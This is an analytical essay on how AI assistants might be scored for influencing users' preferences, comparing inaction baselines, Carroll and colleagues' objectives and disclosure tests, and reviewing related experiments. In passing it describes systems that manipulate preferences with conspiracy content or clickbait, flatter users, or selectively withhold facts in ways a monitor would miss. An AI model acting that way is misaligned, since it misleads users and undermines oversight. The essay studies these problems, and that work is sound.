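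An assistant's words can have delayed effects too. Suppose it mentions to Maya in January which farm supplies the meat box, and the name means nothing to her. In March, a newspaper reports on conditions at the farm, and her values change because she knows she has been eating its meat. A comparison made just after the January message would show no difference in her values. A rollout could show one, but only if it included the report and Maya's reaction to it.

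Rollouts also don't solve the problem of small shifts that add up. Suppose each message lowers Maya's rating of the meat box by 0.02, and the assistant sends 300 messages in a year. Her rating falls from 10 to 4, which is below the 6 she gives the vegetable box. But the baseline for each message already includes the effects of all the previous ones, so no single comparison shows a shift of more than 0.02.

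How much this matters depends on the formula. If the penalty is proportional to the shift, 300 shifts of 0.02 incur the same total penalty as one shift of 6, and the assistant gains nothing by going slowly. If the penalty is the square of the shift, the small shifts incur a total penalty of 0.12 and the large one incurs 36. Designers would probably also need to ignore shifts below some threshold, because estimates of people's preferences are noisy. If that threshold were 0.05, the small shifts would incur no penalty at all. Kanwal and Tran's limits could catch the drift because they apply to the distance from a reference path that does not restart after every message.

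Restarting can even stop someone from recovering. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that makes a new plan at every step. Each plan treats Bob's current state as the start and scores each step by the preferences he would have by then if the system left him alone. Suppose Bob is already in his influenced state and, left alone, would return to his natural state one step later. The system then scores the present step by his influenced preferences, which rate conspiracy content at 100 and showing him nothing at −100, and all later steps by his natural preferences. Its best plan is to show him the content once more and then stop. But showing it keeps him influenced, so the system makes the same plan at the next step and never stops.

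A stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to correct mistakes. If the assistant exaggerates the conditions on the farm, Maya's false belief is part of the baseline by the next turn. The assistant gets no further penalty for leaving that belief alone, but correcting it could shift her values again and bring a new penalty.

All of this assumes that doing nothing for one step is fairly harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. An assistant could be in a similar position halfway through an explanation. If it has just told Maya there is something she ought to know about the farm, silence would leave her imagining the worst, and almost any account it gave next would look mild by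 comparison. A better baseline for the car would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is hard to define such a baseline in a way that works for every task.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Another approach is to choose an objective that takes changing preferences into account from the start. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, three of which use the inaction policy as a baseline. Two of these depend on how the person's preferences would evolve under inaction, and the third depends on whether each possible self would prefer the system's policy to inaction. They test the objectives on small examples, including Bob's and two others.

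The first example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Carroll and colleagues' adaptation, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't trying to become one, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it. In the second example, a recommender can show a reader either ordinary news, which counts as inaction, or clickbait. The reader prefers clickbait at first, but it makes them disillusioned with the recommendations.

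The table shows what a system would do under each objective. Bob's column assumes at least three steps, and the clickbait column assumes fewer.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Shows conspiracy content | Leaves him alone | Clickbait on the last step only |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Shows conspiracy content | Pushes him into poetry, except on the last step | News |
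| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system must not alter their natural path | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
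| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

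Only the last objective and the constrained one leave both Bob and Derek alone and give the reader news, whichever set of preferences a designer favours. But Diana was too tired to want a nudge to exercise, and her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Any objective that protects Bob from conspiracy theories by leaving him in his natural state therefore also leaves Diana without the nudge.

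Carroll and colleagues also try to place current training methods in this scheme. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. This resembles final reward if each word or part of a word counts as a step, because people judge an answer after reading all of it, when it may already have changed their preferences. But if each reply counts as a step, it looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues think final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores what they wanted beforehand. They suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people or hide information from them.

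### Derek's natural preferences push him into poetry

The natural shifts objective scores every step by the preferences the person would have had at that point under the inaction policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

Carroll and colleagues say that this objective resembles both the natural-preference term in their 2022 penalty and Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives. It improves on using initial preferences because it lets people change as they would have anyway. If someone using a therapy chatbot would have begun to question an unhealthy habit of thought by the summer even without the chatbot, the objective stops scoring the chatbot by the old habit at that point.

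In Derek's case, though, it leads to a bad result. Without the assistant, he would still want to be a poet but would not write. His natural preferences are therefore the ambitious ones at every step, which favour a life of poetry. Suppose that under these preferences each month as a poet scores 10 and each month without poetry scores 0. Over a year, pushing him into poetry scores 120 and leaving him alone scores 0. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Derek rates each step at −10 once he is a poet, but the objective gives that rating no weight.

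The assistant has no motive to change Derek's preferences as such, since it would score just as well if he became a poet and went on loving it. But it can only give his natural self the life he wants by turning him into someone who doesn't want it. It could do this through disclosures alone, by telling him about real poets who started late and real magazines that are looking for new work. So the objective can lead an assistant to push a person off the path that the objective uses as its standard.

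The clickbait example has the same structure. Without clickbait, the reader would never become disillusioned, so their natural preferences at every step are those of someone who still trusts the recommendations and enjoys clickbait. The recommender serves clickbait repeatedly and loses nothing when the real reader stops trusting it, because its score is based on those natural preferences.

Carroll and colleagues also object that the natural path need not be good. Designers who take it as the standard give up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

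### Keeping to the natural path exactly

The constrained objective scores each step by the person's actual preferences, as real-time reward does, but it only allows policies that leave the natural path unchanged. This rules out influence by definition, which protects both Bob and Derek, but it also rules out nearly everything else. For all five examples in Carroll and colleagues' main table, the policy listed for this objective is inaction. That is partly because the examples are so small. Bob's recommender has only two actions, and one changes his mind, so only doing nothing satisfies the constraint.

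An assistant has many more actions available, and some would satisfy the constraint. It could place an order that Maya had already decided on, as long as doing so changed nothing in her mind. But the constraint requires the probabilities of all her possible paths to be exactly what they would be without the assistant. A recipe that gave her a slight taste for fennel would violate it, just as converting her to veganism would. A warning about the van could also violate it if the designers had not separated beliefs from preferences.

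Even a silent assistant might break the rule, since Maya may do less research of her own when she relies on it. The assistant might have to tell her about the farm at random, with some fixed probability, to reproduce how her preferences would have changed without it.

### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues' last objective allows influence, but only if every version of the person agrees that the result is at least as good as inaction. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

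$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward when $\theta$'s preferences score every step. $\Theta$ contains every cognitive state that some policy could produce, including states that the person will never actually be in. Inaction always qualifies, since it is exactly as good as itself. To avoid settling for inaction when something better is available, the system must then choose a policy that is *Pareto efficient* among those that qualify, meaning that no other qualifying policy is better for one self without being worse for another. This gives the objective its name, ParetoUD.

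The rule has an advantage over any weighted sum because it never compares one self's numbers with another's. If all of Maya's new values were ten times larger, the same policies would pass. The rule also extends a test that Pettigrew proposed in 2022, under which the person should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues apply the test to whole policies and to every self the system could bring about.

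In another of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, so no policy is best for every possible Taylor. But all three selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the rule allows the system to encourage either career and forbids it to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues let the tie between the two careers be broken arbitrarily, and Taylor might reasonably object to having a career chosen that way.

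Most disagreements between selves are harder to resolve. Natural Bob loses 110 for each step that shows conspiracy content instead of nothing, so he vetoes any policy that shows it. Unhappy Derek vetoes poetry, and tired Diana vetoes the nudge. A fact whose only effect is to reverse someone's strict preference between two options is also vetoed, because the new choice is a loss by their old values.

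A more capable assistant may be allowed to do less, because every version of Maya it could bring about has a veto, and a persuasive assistant could bring about more versions than a clumsy one. If some possible series of messages would make her hate unsolicited advice more than spoiled meat, that version of her could veto the warning about the van today, even if the assistant never intended to send those messages.

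The rule can also be too permissive. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Under ParetoUD, the system does this because every version of Charlie prefers the result to inaction. But Charlie rated his situation at −1 before, and the anxious Charlie rates his at −5, because he still misses his target and now worries about it. Each version rates how much water he drinks, and none can object to being made more anxious. Carroll and colleagues consider this result hard to assess. They say elsewhere that their model can express preferences about influence only indirectly, and that letting people rate the changes themselves might help.

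### When doing nothing is the only option left

Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is very conservative, and that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes. They reply that this can be useful to know, because if a system can do nothing clearly good by the standards of every self the person might become, its designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build it. Under any of the other seven objectives, some self could be worse off because the system exists.

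The reply works best for a system whose whole purpose is in dispute. If a company planned a feed for Bob and found that every profitable version failed the test, it would have a good reason to stop. The reply works less well for tutors and therapy chatbots, which people often use because they want to change. For example, a student who hates mathematics could veto the lessons that would have taught them to love it. Carroll and colleagues themselves say that beneficial influence may be the main point of such systems.

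They conclude that designers must choose between adding value only where it is unambiguous, which risks favouring inaction, and making difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about the second option because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. A friend who knew about the farm would probably decide whether to mention it without checking that every possible version of Maya approved.

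## Turning the baseline into a test of which facts to disclose

Designers can't give an assistant a friend's judgement just by asking for it, so they need a rule for which facts it should mention. Nobody seems to have published a test for judging individual disclosures by natural preference evolution. The four tests here are new. They adapt the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 and three of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024, though neither paper suggests using its formulas this way.

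### Four tests for one fact

Maya is about to sign up for a year of meat boxes. She rates meat at 10 and vegetables at 6, but learning how the farm keeps its animals would change those ratings to 2 and 7. Let $p$ be the chance that she would learn about the farm soon after signing if the assistant never mentioned it. By then she would have committed to meat for the year. Assume for now that a silent assistant affects her no more than having no assistant would, and that the fact would change her ratings in the same way whoever told her.

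The *matching test* measures how far a disclosure takes Maya from her natural path. She is certain to have her new values if the assistant tells her and has them with probability $p$ if it doesn't, so telling her is a departure of $1-p$. This ignores the short delay before she might have found out for herself. The constrained objective of 2024 allows no departure, so under a strict version of this test the assistant could speak only if she were sure to find out anyway. A more lenient designer might allow departures of up to 0.2, and any fact with a $p$ of at least 0.8 would then pass.

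The *penalty test* lets a benefit outweigh the departure. By her new values, Maya gains 5 from having vegetables instead of meat, so with a penalty weight of $w$, telling her scores

$$5 - w(1-p).$$

If the weight is 10, telling her passes the test when $p$ is above 0.5. If the weight is 50, $p$ has to be above 0.9, and if the weight is less than 5, telling her always passes. The distance formula from 2022 also happens to give a departure of $1-p$ here, because the vegetable box is worth 7 by her new values and an average of $6+p$ by her natural ones.

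The *natural-values test* scores both boxes by the values Maya would have had without the disclosure. These are her new values with probability $p$ and her old ones otherwise. If the assistant tells her, she takes the vegetable box, which scores $7p + 6(1-p) = 6+p$. If it keeps quiet, she takes the meat box, which scores $2p + 10(1-p) = 10-8p$. The difference is

$$(6+p) - (10-8p) = 9p-4,$$

so telling her passes only if $p$ is above 4/9, or about 44%. The objective in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* would give a tie here, because it would also use her natural values to work out which box she picks.

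The *unanimity test* requires every version of Maya to accept the disclosure. Telling her is a loss of 4 by her old values and a gain of 5 by her new ones, so the version with the old values rejects it. Neither figure depends on the chance $p$, so the disclosure fails even if Maya is certain to learn about the farm the day after she signs and would then spend a year receiving a box she rates at 2.

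| Chance of learning anyway ($p$) | Matching test: departure | Penalty test, weight 10 | Natural-values test | Unanimity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −5 | −4 | Fails |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −4 | −3.1 | Fails |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −2 | −1.3 | Fails |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Fails |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 | Fails |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Fails |

The exact thresholds don't mean much. The natural-values test adds a gain measured by Maya's new values to a loss measured by her old ones, which assumes that the two share a scale. If all her new ratings were ten times larger, telling her would score $54p-4$ and would pass once $p$ was above about 7%. The penalty test has the same weakness, since the gain of 5 would become 50, but the matching and unanimity tests avoid it.

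Pettigrew's before-and-after test for nudges is less strict than the unanimity rule, which generalizes it. Carroll and colleagues explain that it uses each self's overall verdict, which can give some weight to what the person values at other times. If Maya today gives a weight of $v$ to the values she would come to have and $1-v$ to her present ones, her verdict on the disclosure is $5v - 4(1-v) = 9v-4$. This is the natural-values formula with $v$ in place of $p$. The natural-values test therefore treats the chance that Maya would have formed her new values anyway as the weight those values deserve.

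It is hard to see why those two quantities should be equal. Someone might care a great deal about how she would see things if she were better informed, yet have almost no chance of becoming better informed on her own. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that an assistant that learns only from a user's past preferences gives all the weight to the user's past selves and none to future ones. The natural-values test also weights them this way when $p$ is zero.

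### Why the tests favour facts people would learn anyway

In the matching, penalty and natural-values tests, a disclosure does better the more likely Maya was to learn the fact without it. Ordinary advice, however, is worth less to her the more likely she was to learn the fact anyway. Suppose the refrigeration in the supplier's van is broken, and Maya has a chance $q$ of finding that out before she signs. A warning saves her from spoiled meat only if she wouldn't have found out, so it is worth $6(1-q)$ to her.

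Suppose two facts about the farm would change Maya's values in the same way. One is in a popular documentary that she has a 90% chance of watching. The assistant worked out the other by comparing inspection reports that nobody else has put together, and she has a 1% chance of coming across it. The documentary's fact scores 4.1 on the natural-values test and the assistant's discovery scores −3.91, so an assistant that followed the test would tell her the first and withhold the second. As assistants get better at finding things that people can't find alone, more of what they know would fail the test.

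The tests also favour customers who read everything before signing. Such a customer has a high $p$, while one who is too busy to do so, or who trusts the assistant, has a low one. The assistant would tell the first customer about the farm but not the second, who needs the information more.

There is some reason to be suspicious of rare facts. If only the assistant knows a fact, other people haven't had a chance to dispute it, and Maya can't ask friends about it, so she has to take the assistant's word. That is a reason for the assistant to check the fact and show her the inspection reports. The tests don't address this concern, because they already assume that the fact is true and would penalize it just as heavily if she could verify it in a minute.

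Judging by hindsight doesn't remove the problem. *Reflective endorsement*, one of the constraints Kanwal and Tran propose, limits how dissatisfied a person would be with what happened, judged by the preferences they end up with. If the assistant tells Maya about the farm, she ends up with vegetables and prefers them, so her dissatisfaction is 0. If it doesn't tell her, her dissatisfaction is 5 if she later finds out and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of $5p$. This constraint never counts against telling her, so it favors disclosure more than the other tests do. But it barely discourages silence when $p$ is small, because Maya has nothing to regret if she never finds out.

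Rules written directly for AI advisers can omit $p$. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note, includes draft instructions for when an assistant should raise something the user hasn't asked about. The threshold depends on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be, and one sign that the assistant should speak is that a person with integrity would feel they ought to. The assistant should also make clear that it is raising a separate point. These instructions don't depend on whether the user would have heard the point elsewhere.

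Forethought suggests that an assistant deciding whether to challenge how a user has framed a decision should ask if the user would thank it "either now or in hindsight". Maya would thank the assistant in hindsight, so the disclosure passes this test, though it fails the unanimity test, which effectively requires thanks both now and in hindsight. Accepting either one also allows anything that changes people's preferences thoroughly enough to make them grateful, so Forethought's test needs the other safeguards in the draft.

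### The same fact at one year and at ten

The chance $p$ has no fixed value until someone decides how long Maya has to come across the fact. Suppose she meets it at a steady rate of 10% a year, so that after $t$ years

$$p = 1 - e^{-0.1t}.$$

After one year, $p$ is about 0.095 and telling her scores −3.1 on the natural-values test. After ten years, $p$ is 0.63 and the score is 1.7. The score crosses zero at $t = 10\ln(9/5)$, about 5.9 years. (If "10% a year" means a separate one-in-ten chance each year, it crosses zero after 5.6 years.) The penalty test's result changes after 6.9 years with a weight of 10, and after 23 years with a weight of 50.

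Whether the assistant should tell her can depend on how far ahead its designer looks. One year seems like the natural period to use because the contract lasts that long. Telling her fails the test over that period, so the assistant would keep quiet. But people often stay with a supplier for much longer than they planned to. If the contract renews automatically, a designer who looks ten years ahead would have the assistant tell her today.

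Even with a fixed horizon, the result depends on which steps are scored. The natural-shifts objective of 2024 adds up a score for every step instead of using only the last one. If Maya would stay on the meat box throughout, the early years, when she would probably still have her old values, count heavily against telling her. The running total doesn't turn positive until about 13.2 years after she signs. Scoring only the last step gives 5.9 years for the same fact and the same 10% rate.

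A disclosure's effect can also change over time. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports an experiment in which the shifts in people's reported values after talking to a language model had nearly disappeared by the last phase, and no remaining difference from the control group was statistically significant after correction. Suppose Maya had an even chance of returning to her old values within a year of hearing about the farm. The departure would be close to 1 just after the conversation but about 0.4 at the end of the year, because she would then have her new values with probability 0.5 instead of 0.095. If the designers waited until then to measure it, the assistant's influence would look smaller, even though Maya would have spent the whole year with the box she chose under that influence. Other effects last much longer, such as the changes in conspiracy beliefs that the same paper mentions.

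Designers would also need real rates to put into the formula. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests how well assistants track users' changing preferences, gives each event in a simulated user's life a 15% chance of changing some of that user's preferences. If that rate applied to Maya's feelings about meat, $p$ would pass 4/9 at the fourth event. But the rate is a simulation setting, and it covers any change in everyday preferences, not the effect of one fact. *HorizonBench* uses newly collected data on 52 everyday preferences because earlier studies had followed broad personality traits over many years.

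### When silence is the departure

So far, we have treated the assistant's silence as having no influence on Maya, which is wrong if the assistant takes over research she would have done herself. Suppose that without the assistant, she would have had an 80% chance of finding an inspection report on the farm. If the assistant compares suppliers for her and leaves the report out, its silence lowers her chance of learning about the farm from 80% to zero.

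On the matching test, silence now departs from the natural path by 0.8, and telling her departs by only 0.2. In general, silence departs by $p$ and telling her departs by $1-p$, so telling her is closer to the natural path whenever she would more likely than not have found out. On the penalty test with a weight of 10, silence now loses $10p$, and telling her comes out ahead once $p$ is above one quarter instead of one half.

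Both options fail the unanimity test. Without the assistant, Maya would have had a 0.8 probability of finding the report and choosing vegetables, and otherwise she would have chosen meat. By her old values, this baseline is worth 6.8 on average and telling her is worth 6, so telling her fails. By her new values, the baseline is worth 6 on average and silence is worth 2, so silence fails. Inaction always passes this test, but here it would have meant never offering to do the research.

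The assistant could also satisfy the unanimity and matching tests by telling a random 80% of customers like Maya. This would reproduce the natural path exactly, but the assistant would be deliberately leaving one customer in five uninformed. It would be more sensible to preserve her search by telling her that the assistant hasn't covered animal welfare and linking to the inspection reports.

A true statement can have the same effect as silence. If the assistant says that the farm passed its last inspection, Maya may feel she has checked enough and stop looking. Suppose this cuts her chance of learning about the conditions from 80% to 10%, a departure of 0.7 from the baseline with no assistant. A monitor that looked only for changes in her values would find nothing wrong, because they stay the same.

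The baseline is most useful for catching omissions, which checks on individual statements tend to miss. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark for spotting how people manipulate information in conversation, groups selective withholding with full disclosure because neither contradicts any facts. It distinguishes withholding, where a speaker reveals only some of the truth, from evasion, where the speaker avoids the question. An assistant could do either to Maya without saying anything false.

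Some withholding is plainly good. *The Reasons AI May Act Secretive*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a model that doesn't share a user's credit card details, but warns that other omissions can cause harm. The baseline doesn't distinguish these cases by their purpose, but it can show how much withholding a fact changed what a person would otherwise have learned, provided that designers compare the assistant with having no assistant, not with a silent copy of it.

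### Harder cases

Suppose a man asks his clinic's assistant whether he carries the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable condition. The answer could change whether he wants children and how much he cares about his career. If the baseline is the same assistant keeping quiet, he might not find out for years, so $p$ is small and telling him is a large departure from the baseline. If the baseline is a clinic without the assistant, a doctor would give him the result next week, so $p$ is close to 1. The same answer can therefore pass or fail the tests depending on which baseline the designers choose, even though most people would think he is entitled to it.

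His sister has the same test but decides that she doesn't want to know the result. If her $p$ is the same as his and the news would affect her values in the same way, volunteering the result to her gets the same score as answering him, because none of the disclosure tests takes into account whether the person wants to know.

Designers could account for it by scoring the conversation as well as its consequences. In the 2024 model, a person's reward function can rate the system's actions directly. Suppose Maya asks about the farm, and every version of her puts a value of 5 on getting a straight answer. Telling her is then worth 11 by her old values, against 10 for silence, and 12 by her new ones, against 2, so it passes even the unanimity test. If she valued an answer at 3, telling her would be worth only 9 by her old values and would fail the test. The result therefore depends on how accurately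 someone can put a number on her wish to be told. How much authority such a request should have is a question about consent.

The tests do worse when somebody is hiding the fact from the person. Suppose a man hopes for promotion at a chemical company that has paid former workers to keep quiet about illnesses caused by its products. If he knew, he would stop wanting to build a career there. The gains and losses are the same as in Maya's case. Without the cover-up, he would have had a 60% chance of hearing about the illnesses, and telling him would score 1.4 on the natural-values test. The cover-up reduces that chance to 2%, and the score falls to −3.82. The test therefore makes it wrong for anyone's assistant to reveal the fact because the company hid it more effectively.

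Designers could respond by calculating $p$ as if nobody had hidden anything. But people consider many company secrets legitimate, such as recipes and salaries, so the designers would have to decide which kinds of secrecy to remove from the calculation. Once they decide that the man ought to have been able to learn about the illnesses, they have mostly decided whether the assistant should tell him, and $p$ adds little.

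The way an assistant presents a fact can also cause trouble. Just before Maya signs, it could show her a real photograph of an injured animal at the farm, or give her the injury rate and explain where the figure comes from. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often works covertly or by exploiting emotional weaknesses. The photograph may show Maya something about the injuries that a percentage can't, so it isn't necessarily manipulative. But if she signs ten seconds later while feeling sick, it has probably affected her choice in a way she had no chance to think over.

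If the photograph and the figure would both leave her ratings at 2 and 7, their scores on the tests can differ only because of how likely she was to see each one. Suppose the photograph comes from the documentary, with $p = 0.6$, and the figure is in an archive, with $p = 0.05$. On the natural-values test, the photograph then scores 1.4 and the figure scores −3.55, so the photograph ranks higher.

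Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, *inner coherence*, might help. It limits the conflict that a system creates between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. If the photograph left Maya unable to bear eating meat while she still believed that the farm's methods were acceptable, that would count as a conflict. But so would the state of someone who had heard a good argument against eating meat and hadn't yet lost the taste for it, so the constraint can't be used to distinguish a shock from an unfinished change of mind.

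The baseline is more helpful for one-sided selections of true facts, as long as designers test the whole selection. Suppose there are ten facts about the two boxes. Five would each raise Maya's rating of meat by 1, five would each lower it by 1, and she has an even chance of hearing each of them on her own. Each fact has a $p$ of one half, so an assistant that tested them one at a time could tell her the five against meat and leave out the rest. But together those five facts would lower her rating by 5, which would have happened without the assistant only once in 1,024 times. If the assistant tells her all ten, her rating doesn't change overall, which is also the average result without it.

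For the last case, suppose there is a 90% chance that Maya's sister will bring up conditions at the farm at dinner next week, angrily and with some exaggeration. After that conversation, Maya would rate meat at 2 and vegetables at 7. If the assistant instead explained the same conditions calmly and accurately, she would rate meat at 5 and vegetables at 7. She would choose vegetables either way, but her feelings about meat would be more moderate if she heard about the farm from the assistant.

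The calm explanation gives Maya values she would never have reached naturally, so its departure on the matching test is 1, the maximum. An angry speech with the same effect as her sister's would have a departure of only 0.1. On the penalty test with a weight of 10, the explanation scores $2-10$, or −8, and the speech scores $5-1$, or 4. The speech still does better if we measure the distance between average ratings. Her average natural rating of meat is 2.8, which is 0.8 from her rating after the speech and 2.2 from her rating after the explanation. The natural-values test gives both options 4.1 because it depends only on which box she ends up with. None of these tests scores the assistant higher for telling her more fairly than her sister would have.

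### Flagging facts for review instead of deciding

A defender could reply that a low $p$ means only that someone should take a closer look, so it is unfair to fault the baseline for rejecting a warning that a sensible reviewer would approve. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that shifts far from the safe ones "should be flagged as warranting more investigation". They acknowledged that any list of safe shifts will probably be incomplete, so their method will penalize some safe policies.

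The reply fits the paper's use of the method to check a recommender before deployment, where one review can cover a policy that will serve millions of people. But the paper also builds the distance into the training objective, where no reviewer can overrule it. A recommender trained that way learns to avoid whatever the formula penalizes, including policies that an investigation would have cleared.

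Reviewing individual disclosures would also be much harder than reviewing a recommender. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day and flags a disclosure in 1% of them. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 833 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Maya is choosing a box this afternoon, so if the assistant has to wait for a reviewer before it mentions the farm, she will probably sign first. Flagging the disclosure would then have the same effect as refusing to make it.

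This flag would also often direct reviewers to the wrong cases. They would see the injury rate from the archive but not the photograph from the documentary, and the calm explanation but not the imitation of an angry sister. If the baseline were the same assistant keeping quiet, they would never see an omission.

The baseline would be more useful for auditing patterns across past conversations. Suppose an operator finds that 70% of its customers come to dislike meat within a year, compared with 10% of similar people who don't use the assistant. The gap gives the operator a reason to read a sample of the conversations and check whether the facts were accurate, whether the assistant left out the other side, and whether anyone earned a commission on vegetable sales. It doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, since the assistant may simply be telling people the truth about farms. The reviewers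 would need their own standards for acceptable influence, because the size of the gap doesn't show whether the influence was acceptable.

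## Whether anyone can know how preferences would have changed

To apply the matching, penalty or natural-values test, someone has to estimate $p$, the chance that Maya would have learned about the farm without her assistant. An audit requires a similar estimate of how customers' tastes would have changed. The usual method is a randomized experiment, in which researchers randomly give an assistant to some people and not others, then compare the groups. Several recent experiments have measured how AI changes what people want, value or believe, but many compared one use of AI with another.

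### What a control group can show

Suppose a food-box company gives an assistant to 1,000 randomly chosen meat customers and leaves another 1,000 without one. A year later, 40% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer vegetables. The second group shows that some customers' tastes would have changed anyway, perhaps because of documentaries or doctors' advice, so the assistant's average effect was 10 percentage points rather than 40.

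Comparing the two groups doesn't show how many people the assistant influenced. Perhaps it won over 10% of customers and didn't change anyone else's preference. Or perhaps it turned 40% toward vegetables who would have stayed with meat, and kept 30% on meat who would have switched. Both possibilities produce the same two percentages, so the share of customers whose preference depends on the assistant could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. The experiment can't narrow this range because no customer is in both groups, which also prevents experiments from measuring path-specific effects.

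Medical researchers sometimes get around this problem by giving the same patient a drug one month and a placebo the next. That can work for hay fever, because the symptoms return when the drug wears off. But Maya can't unlearn a fact about a farm, so an experimenter who tells her in January can't observe her without that knowledge in February.

Averages over narrower groups help up to a point. Suppose that 30% of all customers without the assistant hear about the farm within a year. The figure is 60% among those with a vegetarian in the family, and 35% among those who also never watch documentaries. Maya belongs to all three groups. The natural-values test requires $p$ to be above 44%, so the assistant would tell her about the farm if its designers used the 60% figure, but not if they used either of the others. Philosophers call the problem of which group to use the reference class problem.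 Each further detail about Maya makes the group more like her but leaves fewer people to average over, and estimating a single percentage to within four points takes about 600 people.

Finding out who has heard the fact is also awkward, because asking Maya whether she knows how the farm keeps its animals tells her there is something to know. Similarly, *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites evidence that merely asking people to reflect on their values can shift the values they report. If both groups answer the same questions, this effect should largely cancel out when we compare them, but it remains in any estimate of $p$ itself.

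### Ten minutes with a language model

The same experiment, which compared talking to a language model with reading a fixed text, shows how much a result can depend on change in the control group. After each of three dilemmas, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much various descriptions of people resembled them. The researchers turned these ratings into a score for personal focus, which rises with the weight someone gives to achievement and independence relative to tradition and concern for others.

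The models were told not to recommend anything, and their instructions named no values. Even so, after conversations of up to ten minutes about the second dilemma, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini relative to the readers (between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations). By the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08.

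Between the second and third dilemmas, scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 among people who had talked to a model, but they also rose by 0.11 among the readers, who served as the control group. Both changes narrowed the gap between the groups, so roughly a third of the apparent recovery was drift among the readers.

How much people differed from one another also changed, which the averages don't show. By the last dilemma, individuals' value profiles had moved closer to their group's average among those who had talked to a model and further from it among the readers, a difference of about 27% of the initial spread. Those who had talked to a model had become more alike in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though they hadn't converged on the same ranking. Kanwal and Tran's measure would be close to zero here because it compares averages. The change would still count as influence under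 Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition, which compares whole distributions, if we apply it to the group.

The researchers also couldn't tell which participants had changed. In a preliminary test on 100 people, questionnaires of this length had an average reliability of 0.76, where 1 would mean no measurement error. If the personal-focus score is about that reliable, random error typically moves one person's change score by about 0.58 points, more than the average effect of any of the three models. Participants' seven ratings of the model, including trust and likeability, didn't help either. Together they explained only 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which was not statistically significant.

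The readers' text also came from language models, and the people who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the task. The experiment therefore measures what a conversation and some extra time add to reading. Measuring the effect of having AI at all would have required another group that got neither the conversation nor the text.

### A month of talking to ChatGPT

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study, which followed people's preferences about AI itself. In this 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned some to personal topics and some to non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both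 AI and people.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI: before → after | Change in points | Chose a person: before → after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% → 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% → 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% → 81.6% | −1.5 |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the 12.8-point gap between the personal and non-personal groups' changes is the effect of having personal rather than non-personal conversations with it. If similar people outside the trial warmed to AI by 5 points that month because of news coverage and friends' recommendations, then personal conversations added 6.6 points and non-personal ones took away 6.2, perhaps by getting people used to treating ChatGPT as a tool. If people outside the trial instead cooled toward AI by 3 points, then personal conversations added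 14.6 points and non-personal ones added 1.8. The trial's results fit both possibilities.

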